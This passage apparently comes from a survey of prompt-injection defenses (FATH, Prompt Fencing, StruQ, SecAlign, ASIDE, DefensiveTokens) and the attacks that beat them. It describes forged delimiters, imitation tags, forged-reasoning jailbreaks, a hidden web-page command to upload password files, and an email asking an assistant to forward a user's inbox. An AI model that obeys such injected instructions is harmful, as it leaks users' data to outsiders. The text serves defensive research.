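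1. The software uses HMAC to generate five short tags, one each for the user's instruction, the outside text, the model's reasoning, the authorized answer and any unauthorized answer.
2. It places the instruction and the outside text between their tags.
3. A prompt explains the tags, gives worked examples, and tells the model to put its answer to the user between the "authorized" tags and anything else between the "unauthorized" ones.
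4. Ordinary code extracts the authorized answer and discards the rest.

The software computes the HMAC from a value that changes with each request, not from the instruction or the email, so the tags don't authenticate any text. They are random markers generated by cryptographic means. In the printed examples, each has eight hexadecimal digits, which allows about 4.3 billion values. The code uses exact matching to find the right tags, but the model decides what to write between them.

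Wang and colleagues tested FATH on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. The injected tasks were repeating a web address, answering an unrelated question and classifying a piece of text, with 100 examples for each. Without a defense, an attack that combined several standard tricks succeeded 60% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and task. With FATH, it succeeded at most 4% of the time on Llama 3 and never on GPT-3.5.

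The FATH paper also tested an adaptive attack that added imitation tags and told the model to put the injected answer in the authorized section. This attack never succeeded on GPT-3.5 but succeeded on Llama 3 in 26% to 34% of cases. In a separate test on 510 cases from InjecAgent, it failed every time on both models. Another attack, which used Llama 3's weights to search for effective text, succeeded 70% of the time without a defense and never with FATH.

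Another experiment on GPT-3.5 helps separate the effect of the secret tags from that of the instructions. Depending on the task, the adaptive attack succeeded 6% to 18% of the time when the researchers removed only the tags, and 34% to 56% of the time when they removed only the policy of sorting answers. Both parts helped, but most of the protection came from telling the model how to sort its answers.

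The defense also made the answers somewhat worse. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the average score fell from 7.94 to 6.91 out of ten for GPT-3.5's answers and from 8.31 to 6.73 for Llama 3's. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the code discards the model's reasoning.

Two years later, Weng and colleagues designed stronger attacks on FATH, which competes with their own defense. One presented the injected answer as a fact that the trusted answer had to include. On question-answering tasks, it succeeded 33% of the time against GPT-5-Chat and 22% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another let the model report the injection in the section for discarded text, as long as it also put the injected answer in the trusted section. It succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-5-Chat and 49% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

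The attackers didn't need to know any of the tags, because the model wrote the correct ones around the attacker's answer. The perfect result on GPT-3.5 was therefore partly due to the weakness of the earlier attack. FATH still does well against ordinary injections. In Weng and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of these injections from 69.4% to 2.8% on DeepSeek-Chat and from 69.4% to zero on GPT-5-Chat. On other tasks, the second adaptive attack succeeded against GPT-5-Chat more than half the time.

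### Prompt Fencing

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses real digital signatures and does not expect the model to check them:

1. Software wraps each part of the prompt in a "fence", a pair of XML-style tags that record the type of text, a trust rating and, optionally, the source and time.
2. It hashes the text together with these labels and signs the hash with a private key.
3. A gateway in front of the model checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if any is invalid.
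4. The model receives the labeled text, with instructions never to follow commands in an untrusted fence.

The signature covers the text and its trust rating, which works much like a role, but not the session or the text's position. An attacker who could insert text upstream of the gateway could therefore reuse an old fence. The timestamp would help if the gateway rejected old fences, but Peh's verification procedure does not check their age. In the test system, the software signed the standing instructions once and reused the signed copy.

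Peh tested the method by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro turn restaurant reviews into ratings. Half of the reviews ended by falsely indicating that the review was over and telling the model to output a particular rating. Without fences, the command worked in 141 of 150 attempts on Claude and 119 of 150 on Gemini. With fences and the added instructions, it failed in all 300 attempts. Signing and checking took 2.24 milliseconds per request.

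This improvement almost certainly came from the labels and instructions rather than the signatures. The commands in the reviews did not imitate a fence, so every signature was valid and the gateway had nothing to reject. The labels and instructions would probably have worked just as well unsigned, but Peh did not test this or try an attack adapted to the instructions.

The signatures mattered in a separate test with a single attempt. A review contained a closing tag followed by a forged fence rated "trusted". The gateway found the signature invalid and rejected the prompt before it reached the model. The result should be the same for any exact imitation of a fence, since it depends on a calculation and not on the model's judgment.

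If an attacker imitates a fence inexactly, by changing the brackets or misspelling the tag's name, the gateway may treat the forgery as ordinary text while the model still reads it as a fence. Deng and colleagues' attacks with substitute delimiters exploited the same tolerance in models.

Rejecting the whole prompt also lets an outsider interrupt the service. A supplier could stop the assistant from summarizing an email by putting a closing tag in it. The application can avoid this by converting the angle brackets in outside text to harmless codes before signing it.

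### Why the model can't check the tags itself

Peh leaves the checking to a gateway because language models are unsuited to exact cryptographic calculations. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) measured how well OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b could do a similar task, computing MD5, an old hash function, through a sequence of 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic exactly, and the model had to carry four numbers correctly from each step to the next.

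On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced an answer, and the model was right in 21 of them (62%). Another 71 runs produced no answer, though the researchers had stopped some of these during development.

Each run hashed a single block of data, but an HMAC built on MD5 needs at least four. If errors in different blocks were independent, the model would get all four right about 15% of the time. A 2,000-character email would need 35 blocks, and the model would get them all right about once in 21 million tries. Newer and larger models would probably do much better than gpt-oss-120b, which uses only about 5.5 billion of its parameters for each token.

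A message authentication code (MAC) is less useful than a random marker to a model that only reads it. The application can tell the model which random marker to look for. A MAC is different for every message, so the model has nothing to compare it with and can't tell a real one from any other string of the right length. Putting a MAC in the prompt is therefore of little use unless code has already checked it.

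### A hostile email with a valid signature

Suppose the email assistant's developer does all of this correctly. The software tags every message with its session, position, role and text, and a gateway checks the tags. The supplier then sends the email that moves the delivery to Thursday, with the extra line asking the assistant to forward the whole inbox.

The mail tool returns the email, and the software tags it as tool output, message number four in this session. The tag covers the whole email, including the extra line. The gateway then recomputes the tags for the system message, the user's request, the model's call to the mail tool and the email. All four tags are valid because each label is correct and nobody has altered the messages since the software signed them.

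The model now reads the prompt and either writes the summary or forwards the inbox. If it forwards the inbox, the software will give that tool call a valid tag too, since the call came from the assistant. A longer key would make no difference, and neither would a digital signature from the supplier, because the supplier wrote the extra line.

Signing shows where text came from and that it is unaltered, not how the model will use it.

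As with random markers, the risk to the assistant has two parts. Let ε be the chance that an attacker gets a forged or altered message past the gateway, and p the chance that the model obeys an injected instruction whose label is correct. The attacker's overall chance of success is then at most

ε + p.

Cryptography makes ε tiny, however persuasive the email is. Proofs for schemes such as HMAC hold even against attackers who do more than guess blindly, as long as the hash function is sound and the key stays secret. But researchers can only measure p. The drop from 260 successes to none in Peh's experiment and the 54% success rate against FATH are both measurements of p. In tests where every label was correct, McCauley and colleagues found that p is still large for many models.

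Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, also separates what is proved from what is measured. One part of the design labels each input with its trust level and a nonce that outsiders can't forge, but Shkolnikov describes this label as an instruction to the model that "gives no formal guarantee". In another part, the model first rewrites untrusted text as plain facts. Together, the two parts raised the share of attacks that Gemma 4 26B resisted from 27% to 94%, or to 87% when the attacks adapted to the defense. The proof covers only separate code that controls which actions can run.

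An authentic label can help an attacker, as the encrypted reasoning blocks showed. AWS's documentation page *Thinking encryption* says the signature on a block is used to verify that Claude generated it. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker could get a model to produce reasoning that contained hostile instructions, then plant the valid block in logs that other people might reuse. The signature correctly identified the model as the source. Willison noted that models seem much more likely to follow instructions in what they take to be their own reasoning.

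Signing is most useful when parts of a prompt pass through places an outsider might be able to edit. If one program assembles the prompt and sends it straight to the provider over a secure connection, an outsider has little chance to change it on the way. Stored conversations and messages between agents are more exposed. For these, *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes that each prompt an agent derives from another carry the earlier prompt's signature, while *A2AS* (2025) adds hashes specific to each request and checks them before the model reads the prompt. Signed records can also help investigators work out which email led to an unauthorized action.

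Code can also require a valid signature before a tool runs, which limits what the model can do even after it has been fooled.

### Training models to respect verified labels

Supporters of signing can reply that p is not fixed. Peh treats the instructions about fences as a temporary measure and proposes training models on fenced prompts, penalizing them for crossing a boundary, and changing their attention to give trusted text more weight. The gateway would guarantee that each label was correct, and training would teach the model to respect it.

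This is a reasonable division of labor. Better training on roles can make a false label more useful to an attacker, so verifying labels becomes more worthwhile as training improves.

Peh did not test this kind of training, but training on ordinary role labels offers some indirect evidence. Guo and colleagues made GPT-5-Mini more robust to invented system messages by training it further. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier projects that trained models on examples of prompt injection, one of which also replaced the usual delimiters with special tokens. They considered this training effective but too expensive for many application builders, who might also have to pay for more training whenever a new attack appeared.

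Suo's fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B is closer to what Peh has in mind, because it learned to follow a command that carries a secret mark and ignore the same command without the mark. It resisted every attack in the test but failed to carry out more than a quarter of the genuine commands in the multilingual group.

These results support training models to respect labels, but they don't show that signatures improve that training. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same labels and put a signature-checking gateway in front of only one. Both copies would receive the supplier's email with the same "tool" label, so they should be equally likely to forward the inbox. The copy behind the gateway would do better only against attacks that forge or change labels.

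The gateway also has to pass its verdict to the model in a form that the email's sender can't imitate. Labels made of ordinary characters are a poor choice because near copies can get through. A reserved token would be better because no text in the email could produce it.

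## Public markers that outsiders cannot write

Reserved tokens come closest of the four designs to following Kerckhoffs's principle, because they rely on preventing outsiders from writing the delimiters instead of keeping the format secret. How well they work depends on the software that turns text into tokens and on how the model treats the text between the delimiters.

### Settings in the tokenizer

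Whether a typed delimiter becomes a special token depends on the library's settings, and common libraries have different defaults. By default, OpenAI's tiktoken stops with an error if the text contains the characters of a special token, but a programmer can set it to convert them or treat them as ordinary text. Hugging Face's Transformers library converts them wherever they appear unless the programmer turns on an option called "split_special_tokens". Another option, "add_special_tokens", only controls whether the library adds its own markers, such as one for the start of the text, so turning it off doesn't stop an email from producing a real delimiter.

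The usual Transformers function for chats makes this harder because it inserts all the messages into the template to form one string, then tokenizes that string. Turning on splitting would therefore also break up the template's own delimiters, so a careful developer has to tokenize each message's content separately.

An application that finds a delimiter's characters in an email can do one of three things:

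- Reject the email. As with prompt fencing, this lets an outsider interrupt the service.
- Delete the characters. This alters the email, and a single pass may not be enough, because removing one marker can join two fragments into another.
- Convert them to ordinary tokens. This leaves the email intact, but the model still reads an imitation of a delimiter.

### StruQ

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines reserved tokens with a filter and special training. An application passes its instruction and the outside data separately to a trusted program, the front end, which assembles the model's input. The input's layout comes from Alpaca, an early open chat model, which begins each part with three hash marks, a word ("instruction", "input" or "response") and a colon. StruQ replaces these with five reserved tokens, one for the hash marks, one for the colon and one for each word.

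The front end deletes any characters in the data that would turn into a reserved token, and repeats this until nothing changes. It also deletes double hash marks, which the model sometimes accepted in place of the reserved token. This can damage harmless documents, since Markdown, a common way of formatting plain text, uses double hash marks for headings.

The model then learns from examples that each contain an instruction, usually some data, and a correct response:

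- Half of the examples stay as they are.
- In a quarter, the data also contain an instruction from another example.
- In the remaining quarter, the data contain a fake response followed by another example's instruction, with made-up delimiters.

The correct response always answers the original instruction, so the model learns to ignore instructions in the data.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with 208 tasks. The injected instruction usually told the model to print a particular word. Two of the attacks adapted their text to each task. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a language model proposes injections and improves them over about 100 queries. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the target model's weights and about 256,000 queries per task to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes the attacker's desired output more likely.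 The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Llama | Llama with StruQ | Mistral | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore earlier ones | 12 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Fake response with exact delimiters | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Fake response with near copies (best) | 96 | 1 | 96 | 1 |
| TAP | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| GCG | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

StruQ stopped nearly all the attacks that people had written in advance, with little loss of quality. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of a reference model and preferred Llama's 67.2% of the time before StruQ training and 67.6% after it. For Mistral, the rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

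Chen and colleagues tested near copies of the delimiters, with changed capitals, spacing, spelling or wording. These worked 61% to 93% of the time on the undefended models and at most 1% of the time with StruQ. This result is especially encouraging because borrowed and approximate delimiters worked so often against closed models.

TAP and GCG were harder to stop because they tailored each injection to the task. About two thirds of TAP's injections against StruQ were closely related in meaning to the user's request. When the user asked for directions, for example, the injection was an instruction to print the word to announce the arrival.

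### What the reserved tokens added

Chen and colleagues tested five versions of Llama's delimiters, from all text to all reserved tokens, to find out how much the reserved tokens mattered. In every version, the best attack with exact or nearly exact delimiters succeeded 1% of the time. Only answer quality differed, with a win rate of 67.6% for all reserved tokens, 66.0% for all text and 60.2% to 64.0% for the mixtures.

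This experiment compares two ways of enforcing the same write restriction, so it doesn't show that the restriction is unnecessary. The filter removed double hash marks from the data in every version, so outsiders couldn't write the text delimiters either. Without a filter, according to Chen and colleagues, attacks with the real delimiters would have worked. Reserved tokens are still more convenient, because a tokenizer can keep them out of an email without deleting characters that people use.

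Training also had a large effect by itself. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested text delimiters with no filter against six attacks that did not copy the real delimiters. The best attack succeeded 41% of the time on the undefended model, 16% after training with added instructions alone, and 0% after training that also included fake responses.

Chen and colleagues found that one kind of training backfired. They replaced the real delimiters with fake ones in some examples and trained the model to refuse to answer in those cases. The best attack then succeeded 70% of the time, and the model's win rate fell from 67.2% to 60.3%. Training a model to reject randomized role delimiters with the wrong string could cause similar problems.

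### Escaping outside text

Many applications rely on a filter designed for web pages. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building AI applications, uses Handlebars, a program for filling in templates, as its default format for prompt templates. If a slot in the template has double braces, Handlebars "escapes" the inserted text, which means it substitutes harmless codes for characters that have a special meaning in web pages, such as angle brackets and quotation marks. If the slot has triple braces, Handlebars inserts the text unchanged.

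In the June 2026 trials with forged role markers, Rashidi also tested whether escaping keeps the markers out of prompts. The result depended on the markers' punctuation. The table shows how many types of marker survive escaping in each format and how often GPT-4o mini obeyed an instruction to abandon its task.

| Format of the forged markers | Types that survive | Obeyed, unescaped | Obeyed, escaped |
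|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Human and Assistant labels | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |

Escaping breaks the markers of ChatML, Llama 3 and XML, which all contain angle brackets. It has no effect on Markdown headings or the old Human and Assistant labels. In Llama 2's format, it breaks the angle-bracket markers but not the square-bracket ones. Rashidi concludes that three formats are fully exposed, but the measurements show that only two are, with Llama 2 partly exposed.

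The instruction often worked even when escaping broke the markers. GPT-4o mini still followed the instruction 75% of the time after Handlebars had escaped the XML-style tags. Across all formats, escaping lowered the attack success rate from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini and from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4.1 mini, the drop from 96% to 94% could be due to chance.

Each figure in the table comes from 16 scenarios run three times, so small differences mean little. Rashidi expects escaping to matter more on servers that turn typed markers into real special tokens.

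Developers who rely on escaping have to check it against the format of each model they use. Turning off special tokens when tokenizing outside text avoids this problem, because it works whatever punctuation the delimiters contain. But it can't protect labels such as Human and Assistant, which are ordinary words.

### Training against the wrong answer

Once outsiders can't write the delimiters, the main remaining risk is that the model obeys an instruction in correctly labeled data. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as StruQ, tries to reduce this risk by changing the training while keeping the filter.

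StruQ trains the model only on the right response. SecAlign pairs each right response, y₊, with a wrong one, y₋, that answers the injected instruction. For an input x, training minimizes

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, π₀ is the same probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result gets smaller as the right response becomes more likely, and the wrong one less likely, than under the original model.

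The strongest attack in the SecAlign tests succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. StruQ lowered these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign lowered them to 1% and 8%.

SecAlign worked much less well on some other models. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* reports that the GCG attack succeeded against SecAlign 1.9% of the time on Llama-3-8B, but 64.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 81.7% on Falcon3-7B. A developer can't assume that a low attack success rate on one model will carry over to another.

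### A role label on every token

Instead of marking only the edges of a message, some researchers have built the role into the vector for each token. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), or ISE, proposes adding a second vector for the role:

eₘ = T[xₘ] + S[hₘ].

T[xₘ] is the usual vector for the token xₘ, and S[hₘ] is a learned vector for the token's role. The role hₘ is a number from 0 to 3, one for each of four levels of authority.

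*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens by a quarter turn. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and replaces every pair (a, b) with (−b, a). The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to the model. The model learns what the rotation means from ordinary instruction-following examples, without simulated attacks.

In both designs, trusted software sets the label according to where the text came from. If the supplier's email contains an exact copy of the marker that opens a user message, the software still labels every token of the copy as data.

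Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with models that had the same training but used special tokens to mark the edges of the instruction and data parts of the input, along with a prompt explaining the tokens. In one test, a model scored well if it followed an unrelated instruction in the instruction part but ignored one in the data part. ASIDE's improvement in this score ranged from 12.3 percentage points on Llama 2 7B to 44.1 on Mistral 7B. The quality of the models' answers changed little.

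ASIDE also lowered attack success rates. On BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, the average rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for code. On two sets of attacks based on StruQ's, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. ISE improved on the comparison models by at most two percentage points, but the developers of ASIDE, a competing method, ran this test.

ASIDE had no training against attacks, so these results isolate the effect of the label. They suggest that labeling every token works better than labeling only the edges. But the model still followed more than a quarter of the StruQ-style attacks, even though every token in them carried an unforgeable data label. Adding training like SecAlign's might well lower that figure.

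### Tokens added at run time

DefensiveTokens are special tokens that an application can place before the rest of the input when it handles untrusted text. They are an option for developers who don't want to change a model permanently. They don't mark who is speaking, so the application still needs its usual role delimiters.

The model's developer leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the new tokens' vectors, t. For an input x and correct response y, training minimizes

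−log p(y | t, x),

using examples like StruQ's. The recommended number is five tokens, or about 20,000 adjustable numbers in all. Training took an hour on four high-end graphics chips.

The tests used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the largest test, which had 31,000 examples, fixed attacks succeeded against DefensiveTokens 0.24% of the time on average. The rate was 0.20% to 0.51% for models retrained with StruQ or SecAlign, and more than 11% for defenses that only changed the prompt. DefensiveTokens cut the average success rate of GCG from 95.2% to 48.8%, even though the attacker knew the tokens' vectors.

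Publishing the vectors therefore seems acceptable, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. An attacker would gain little by copying the tokens, because they make the model more resistant. The attacker would need to remove them, which an outsider can't do. The vectors are also about a hundred times larger than those of ordinary tokens, so ordinary text is unlikely to have the same effect.

Their position matters a great deal. On Llama-3.1-8B, putting the five tokens at the end of the input stopped every attack in one test, but lowered the win rate from 29.1% to 5.1%. Putting them at the beginning lowered the win rate only to 28.5%.

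### Attacks that leave the delimiters alone

The low rates for StruQ and SecAlign came from rather narrow tests. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the tests mainly used one injected instruction, to print a particular word. On a benchmark with more varied tasks, a version of GCG adapted to the two defenses scored about 0.20 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the ordinary version.

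Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, kept the instruction to print a word but improved the search. Their attack, ASTRA, uses the model's attention, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The weights in each attention unit add up to 1. If J is the set of tokens in the injected instruction and aⱼ is the weight on token j, ASTRA searches for surrounding text that minimizes

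1 − Σ aⱼ (summed over j in J)

across the units that most affect the output. At zero, the model would be paying attention only to the attacker's instruction. ASTRA then uses ordinary GCG to finish the attack.

Pandya and colleagues tried this on 40 tasks. With 20 added tokens, the limit in the original SecAlign tests, ASTRA succeeded against SecAlign 75% of the time on Mistral and 20% on Llama 3. The rate on Llama 3 rose to 57.5% with 25 tokens and 72.5% with 35, and a real email has room for thousands. StruQ did worse: GCG and ASTRA together broke it on 38 of the 40 tasks for Mistral and 31 for Llama 3.

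Each of these attacks ran the model 256,000 times and required its weights and the whole prompt, including the user's request. A supplier who emails someone else's assistant will rarely know that request. The rates come from only 40 tasks, so they could be off by about 15 percentage points.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) needed much less access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against StruQ, they trained a language model to write injections by trial and error. It had 32 sessions of five attempts per task and succeeded in every case they tested. Most of its attempts imitated a system message in ordinary words, so it did not need StruQ's reserved tokens.

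Nasr and colleagues also attacked *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a successor to SecAlign that adapts the training for agents and gives outside data a separate role called "input". The attack was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts using the target's responses, with up to 800 tries on each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table also includes spotlighting and repeating the user's task after the outside text, two defenses that only change the prompt. The last column is the median number of tries before the first success, excluding scenarios in which the search failed.

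| Model | Added defense | Fixed attack | Search | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated task | 21% | 95% | 14 |
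| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Repeated task | 0% | 69% | 38 |

Meta-SecAlign is a trained version of Llama-3.3-70B, so comparing their rows shows the effect of the training. Training made the fixed attack much less successful, but the search still succeeded in nearly every scenario and needed only 37 tries instead of 14. Spotlighting made almost no difference except on GPT-5 Mini, which was already the hardest model to attack.

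People did at least as well as the search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, participants beat every challenge, and 265 attacks succeeded against spotlighting alone.

Unlike the supplier, the search had access to the target's output after every try. But Meta-SecAlign's weights are public, so the supplier could make the 37 tries on a private copy.

MELON, another of the 12 defenses, gives a rough idea of how much secrecy can help. It runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call both times. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy helped somewhat, but most attacks succeeded anyway.

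Nasr and colleagues did not test ISE, ASIDE or DefensiveTokens. Meta-SecAlign looked just as strong against fixed attacks, so low success rates for such attacks are weak evidence that the other three designs are secure.

### Improvements in 2026

Chen and colleagues revised *Meta-SecAlign* in 2026, adding newer models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Much of the paper is about a problem with SecAlign's training. The injected instruction was always at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, that is often the user's request, so some models returned an empty reply.

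Training with injections at the end of the data reduced Llama-3.3-70B's completion rate on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 59.8% to 15.5%. When Chen and colleagues moved about half of the injections to the beginning, the model completed 84.5%. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% before training.

The revised paper also reports that its defense resists fixed attacks and GCG better overall than SecAlign does. That only partly answers Nasr and colleagues, whose search rewrites whole messages in plain language without relying on GCG. Chen and colleagues assume that a well-written library will keep outside text in its "input" section, but they accept that fake delimiters may still fool the model. They present their work as a first step.

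*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) raises a different objection, that the "input" role is circular because an application must identify hostile content before it can label it correctly, which is the problem the defense is meant to solve. This seems too strong, since the application only needs to know where text came from. It can label everything the mail tool returns as data, hostile or not.

The objection does apply when the source of the text is unclear. If the user copies the supplier's email into a chat message, the software receives it all as text from the user. Chen and colleagues accepted in *StruQ* that people using a chatbot are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data.

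## Whether the model obeys the markers

Developers can hide, randomize, sign or reserve role delimiters to make sure that text reaches the model with the right label. These measures protect the email assistant only if the model then treats the supplier's email as its label requires. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, ICML 2026) argues that models often don't. It describes "role confusion", in which a model treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, whatever role the delimiters give it.

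A model could ignore the line about forwarding the inbox because it detects that the line is part of a tool result, which should work however the attack is worded. It could also ignore the line because it recognizes a familiar kind of attack, but that would leave it exposed to unfamiliar ones. Its reply would look the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined what happens inside the model.

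### Reading the role from inside the model

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers use. A role probe is a small classifier that estimates a token's role from its hidden state. Training a probe on ordinary conversations would reveal little about the effect of the delimiters. Users mostly ask questions and models mostly answer them, so the probe could do well from style alone.

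Ye and colleagues therefore used text that belongs to no role. They took 250 passages from collections of web pages and similar documents, and put a copy of each inside the delimiters for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. The words were identical in all five copies, and filler text kept their positions comparable, so the probe could learn only from the effect of the delimiters. For a hidden state h, it gives role r the probability

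P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ),

where the sum runs over the roles and training sets the values of w and b. The probability for "user" is the token's user score, the probability for "reasoning" its reasoning score, and so on.

The researchers first applied the probe to a conversation in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave advice on growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct delimiters and 83% with none. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, the reasoning score was again 85%, and the user score was only 2%. The probe responded to style even though it had no chance to learn it, so the model seems to represent text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way as text labeled as reasoning.

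Ye and colleagues ran a larger test that was closer to the email assistant's situation. They put 200 conversations inside tool results and measured the scores of the messages that users had written.

| Model | User score in a user message | User score in a tool result | Tool score in a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
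| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Moving the messages into a tool result lowered their user scores by 3 to 12 percentage points, so the delimiters had some effect. But the scores would have dropped to about zero if the delimiters alone had determined them.

For system messages, position mattered most. When the researchers inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system message about 100 tokens into a jumbled conversation, the message's system score was around 5%, while unlabeled text at the beginning scored close to 100%. Chat templates put the system message first, so in training a model can identify it by position just as well as by its label.

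All four models in these tests have open weights and at most 120 billion parameters, so the scores may not be typical of larger closed models.

### Forged reasoning

To test whether role confusion affects behavior, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that contains no delimiters. It adds a paragraph that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. A model has good reason to rely on its own reasoning, but not on an imitation written by a stranger.

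Six OpenAI models were given 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, both directly and with forged reasoning. The models complied with at most 4% of the direct requests. With forged reasoning, they complied with 60% on average. The two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models between 17% and 52%.

The argument in the forged paragraph hardly affected the attack's success, but the style affected it a great deal. Absurd reasons, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When another language model reworded the paragraphs in normal prose but kept their arguments, the success rate dropped from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged text's average reasoning score dropped from 79% to 29%. Before the rewording, it had scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged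 68%.

On gpt-oss-20b, rewriting the attack's fragmentary sentences as standard ones lowered its success rate from 61% to 26%. Replacing only the phrase "The user", which often opens this model's reasoning, lowered it to 42%, while replacing "we" and "us" made little difference.

The attack also worked through a web page that reached an agent as a tool result, with genuine delimiters around it. The agent had to summarize the page, which contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of passwords and keys. The instruction alone succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on every other model. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

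### Does confusion cause the failures?

Ye and colleagues then checked whether the user score could predict which ordinary injections would succeed. They wrote a single command to send out a secret file and framed it in 212 ways. Some framings stated in plain words that the text came from the user or from a tool, others imitated the delimiters of various chat models, and some were filler. They ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b and grouped them by the command's user score. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest.

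The user score predicted success even among framings that declared the same role. In the researchers' statistical model, a user score ten percentage points higher went with about 1.8 times the odds of success. But a framing could raise both the score and the success rate without the higher score causing the success. The rewording experiment is better evidence of a cause because it changed the style and kept the argument, although rewording always changes something besides style.

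*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B the same commands either to carry out or as notes to summarize. A probe could tell the two uses apart from the model's hidden states, even when quotation marks were misleading. It scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Yu and colleagues then altered the part of the hidden state that distinguishes commands from notes, using values from a prompt that called for a different tool. In layers 8 to 16 this never changed the model's choice of tool, but in layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice 82% to 98% of the time. A probe can thus read a role from a layer where changing that role doesn't affect what the model does. Yu and colleagues set the roles by the wording of a user's message, not by delimiters, so their result doesn't contradict the role-confusion study.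 It does mean that a high user score doesn't fully explain why an agent obeyed an email.

### Inexact copies of delimiters

Attackers can imitate delimiters as well as style. Three studies altered or replaced the delimiters in an attack to find out how closely they must match the real ones for the attack to work.

Deng and colleagues took successful attacks from Phantom, their system for finding delimiters by trial and error, and changed the forged delimiters in several ways. They measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would begin the hijacked tool call.

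| Change to the forged delimiters | Probability of the tool call |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Special tokens split into characters | 99.99% |
| Angle brackets replaced by HTML codes | 46.29% |
| Brackets removed | 0.05% |
| Whole template removed | 0.00% |

A careful application splits special tokens this way when it tokenizes an email, but in this test the splitting made practically no difference. Removing the brackets while keeping the names inside them stopped the attack. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model responds more to the general shape of a tag than to particular tokens.

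The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the paper selected attacks whose wording had failed without a template. The test also measures the probability of a token, not an attack success rate.

Chang and colleagues tested an attack that alters a random 10% of the template's characters to get past software that searches for known delimiters. They tried deleting, replacing and inserting characters on Qwen3, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4, with five random versions of each. Every version still beat plain injection on AgentDojo.

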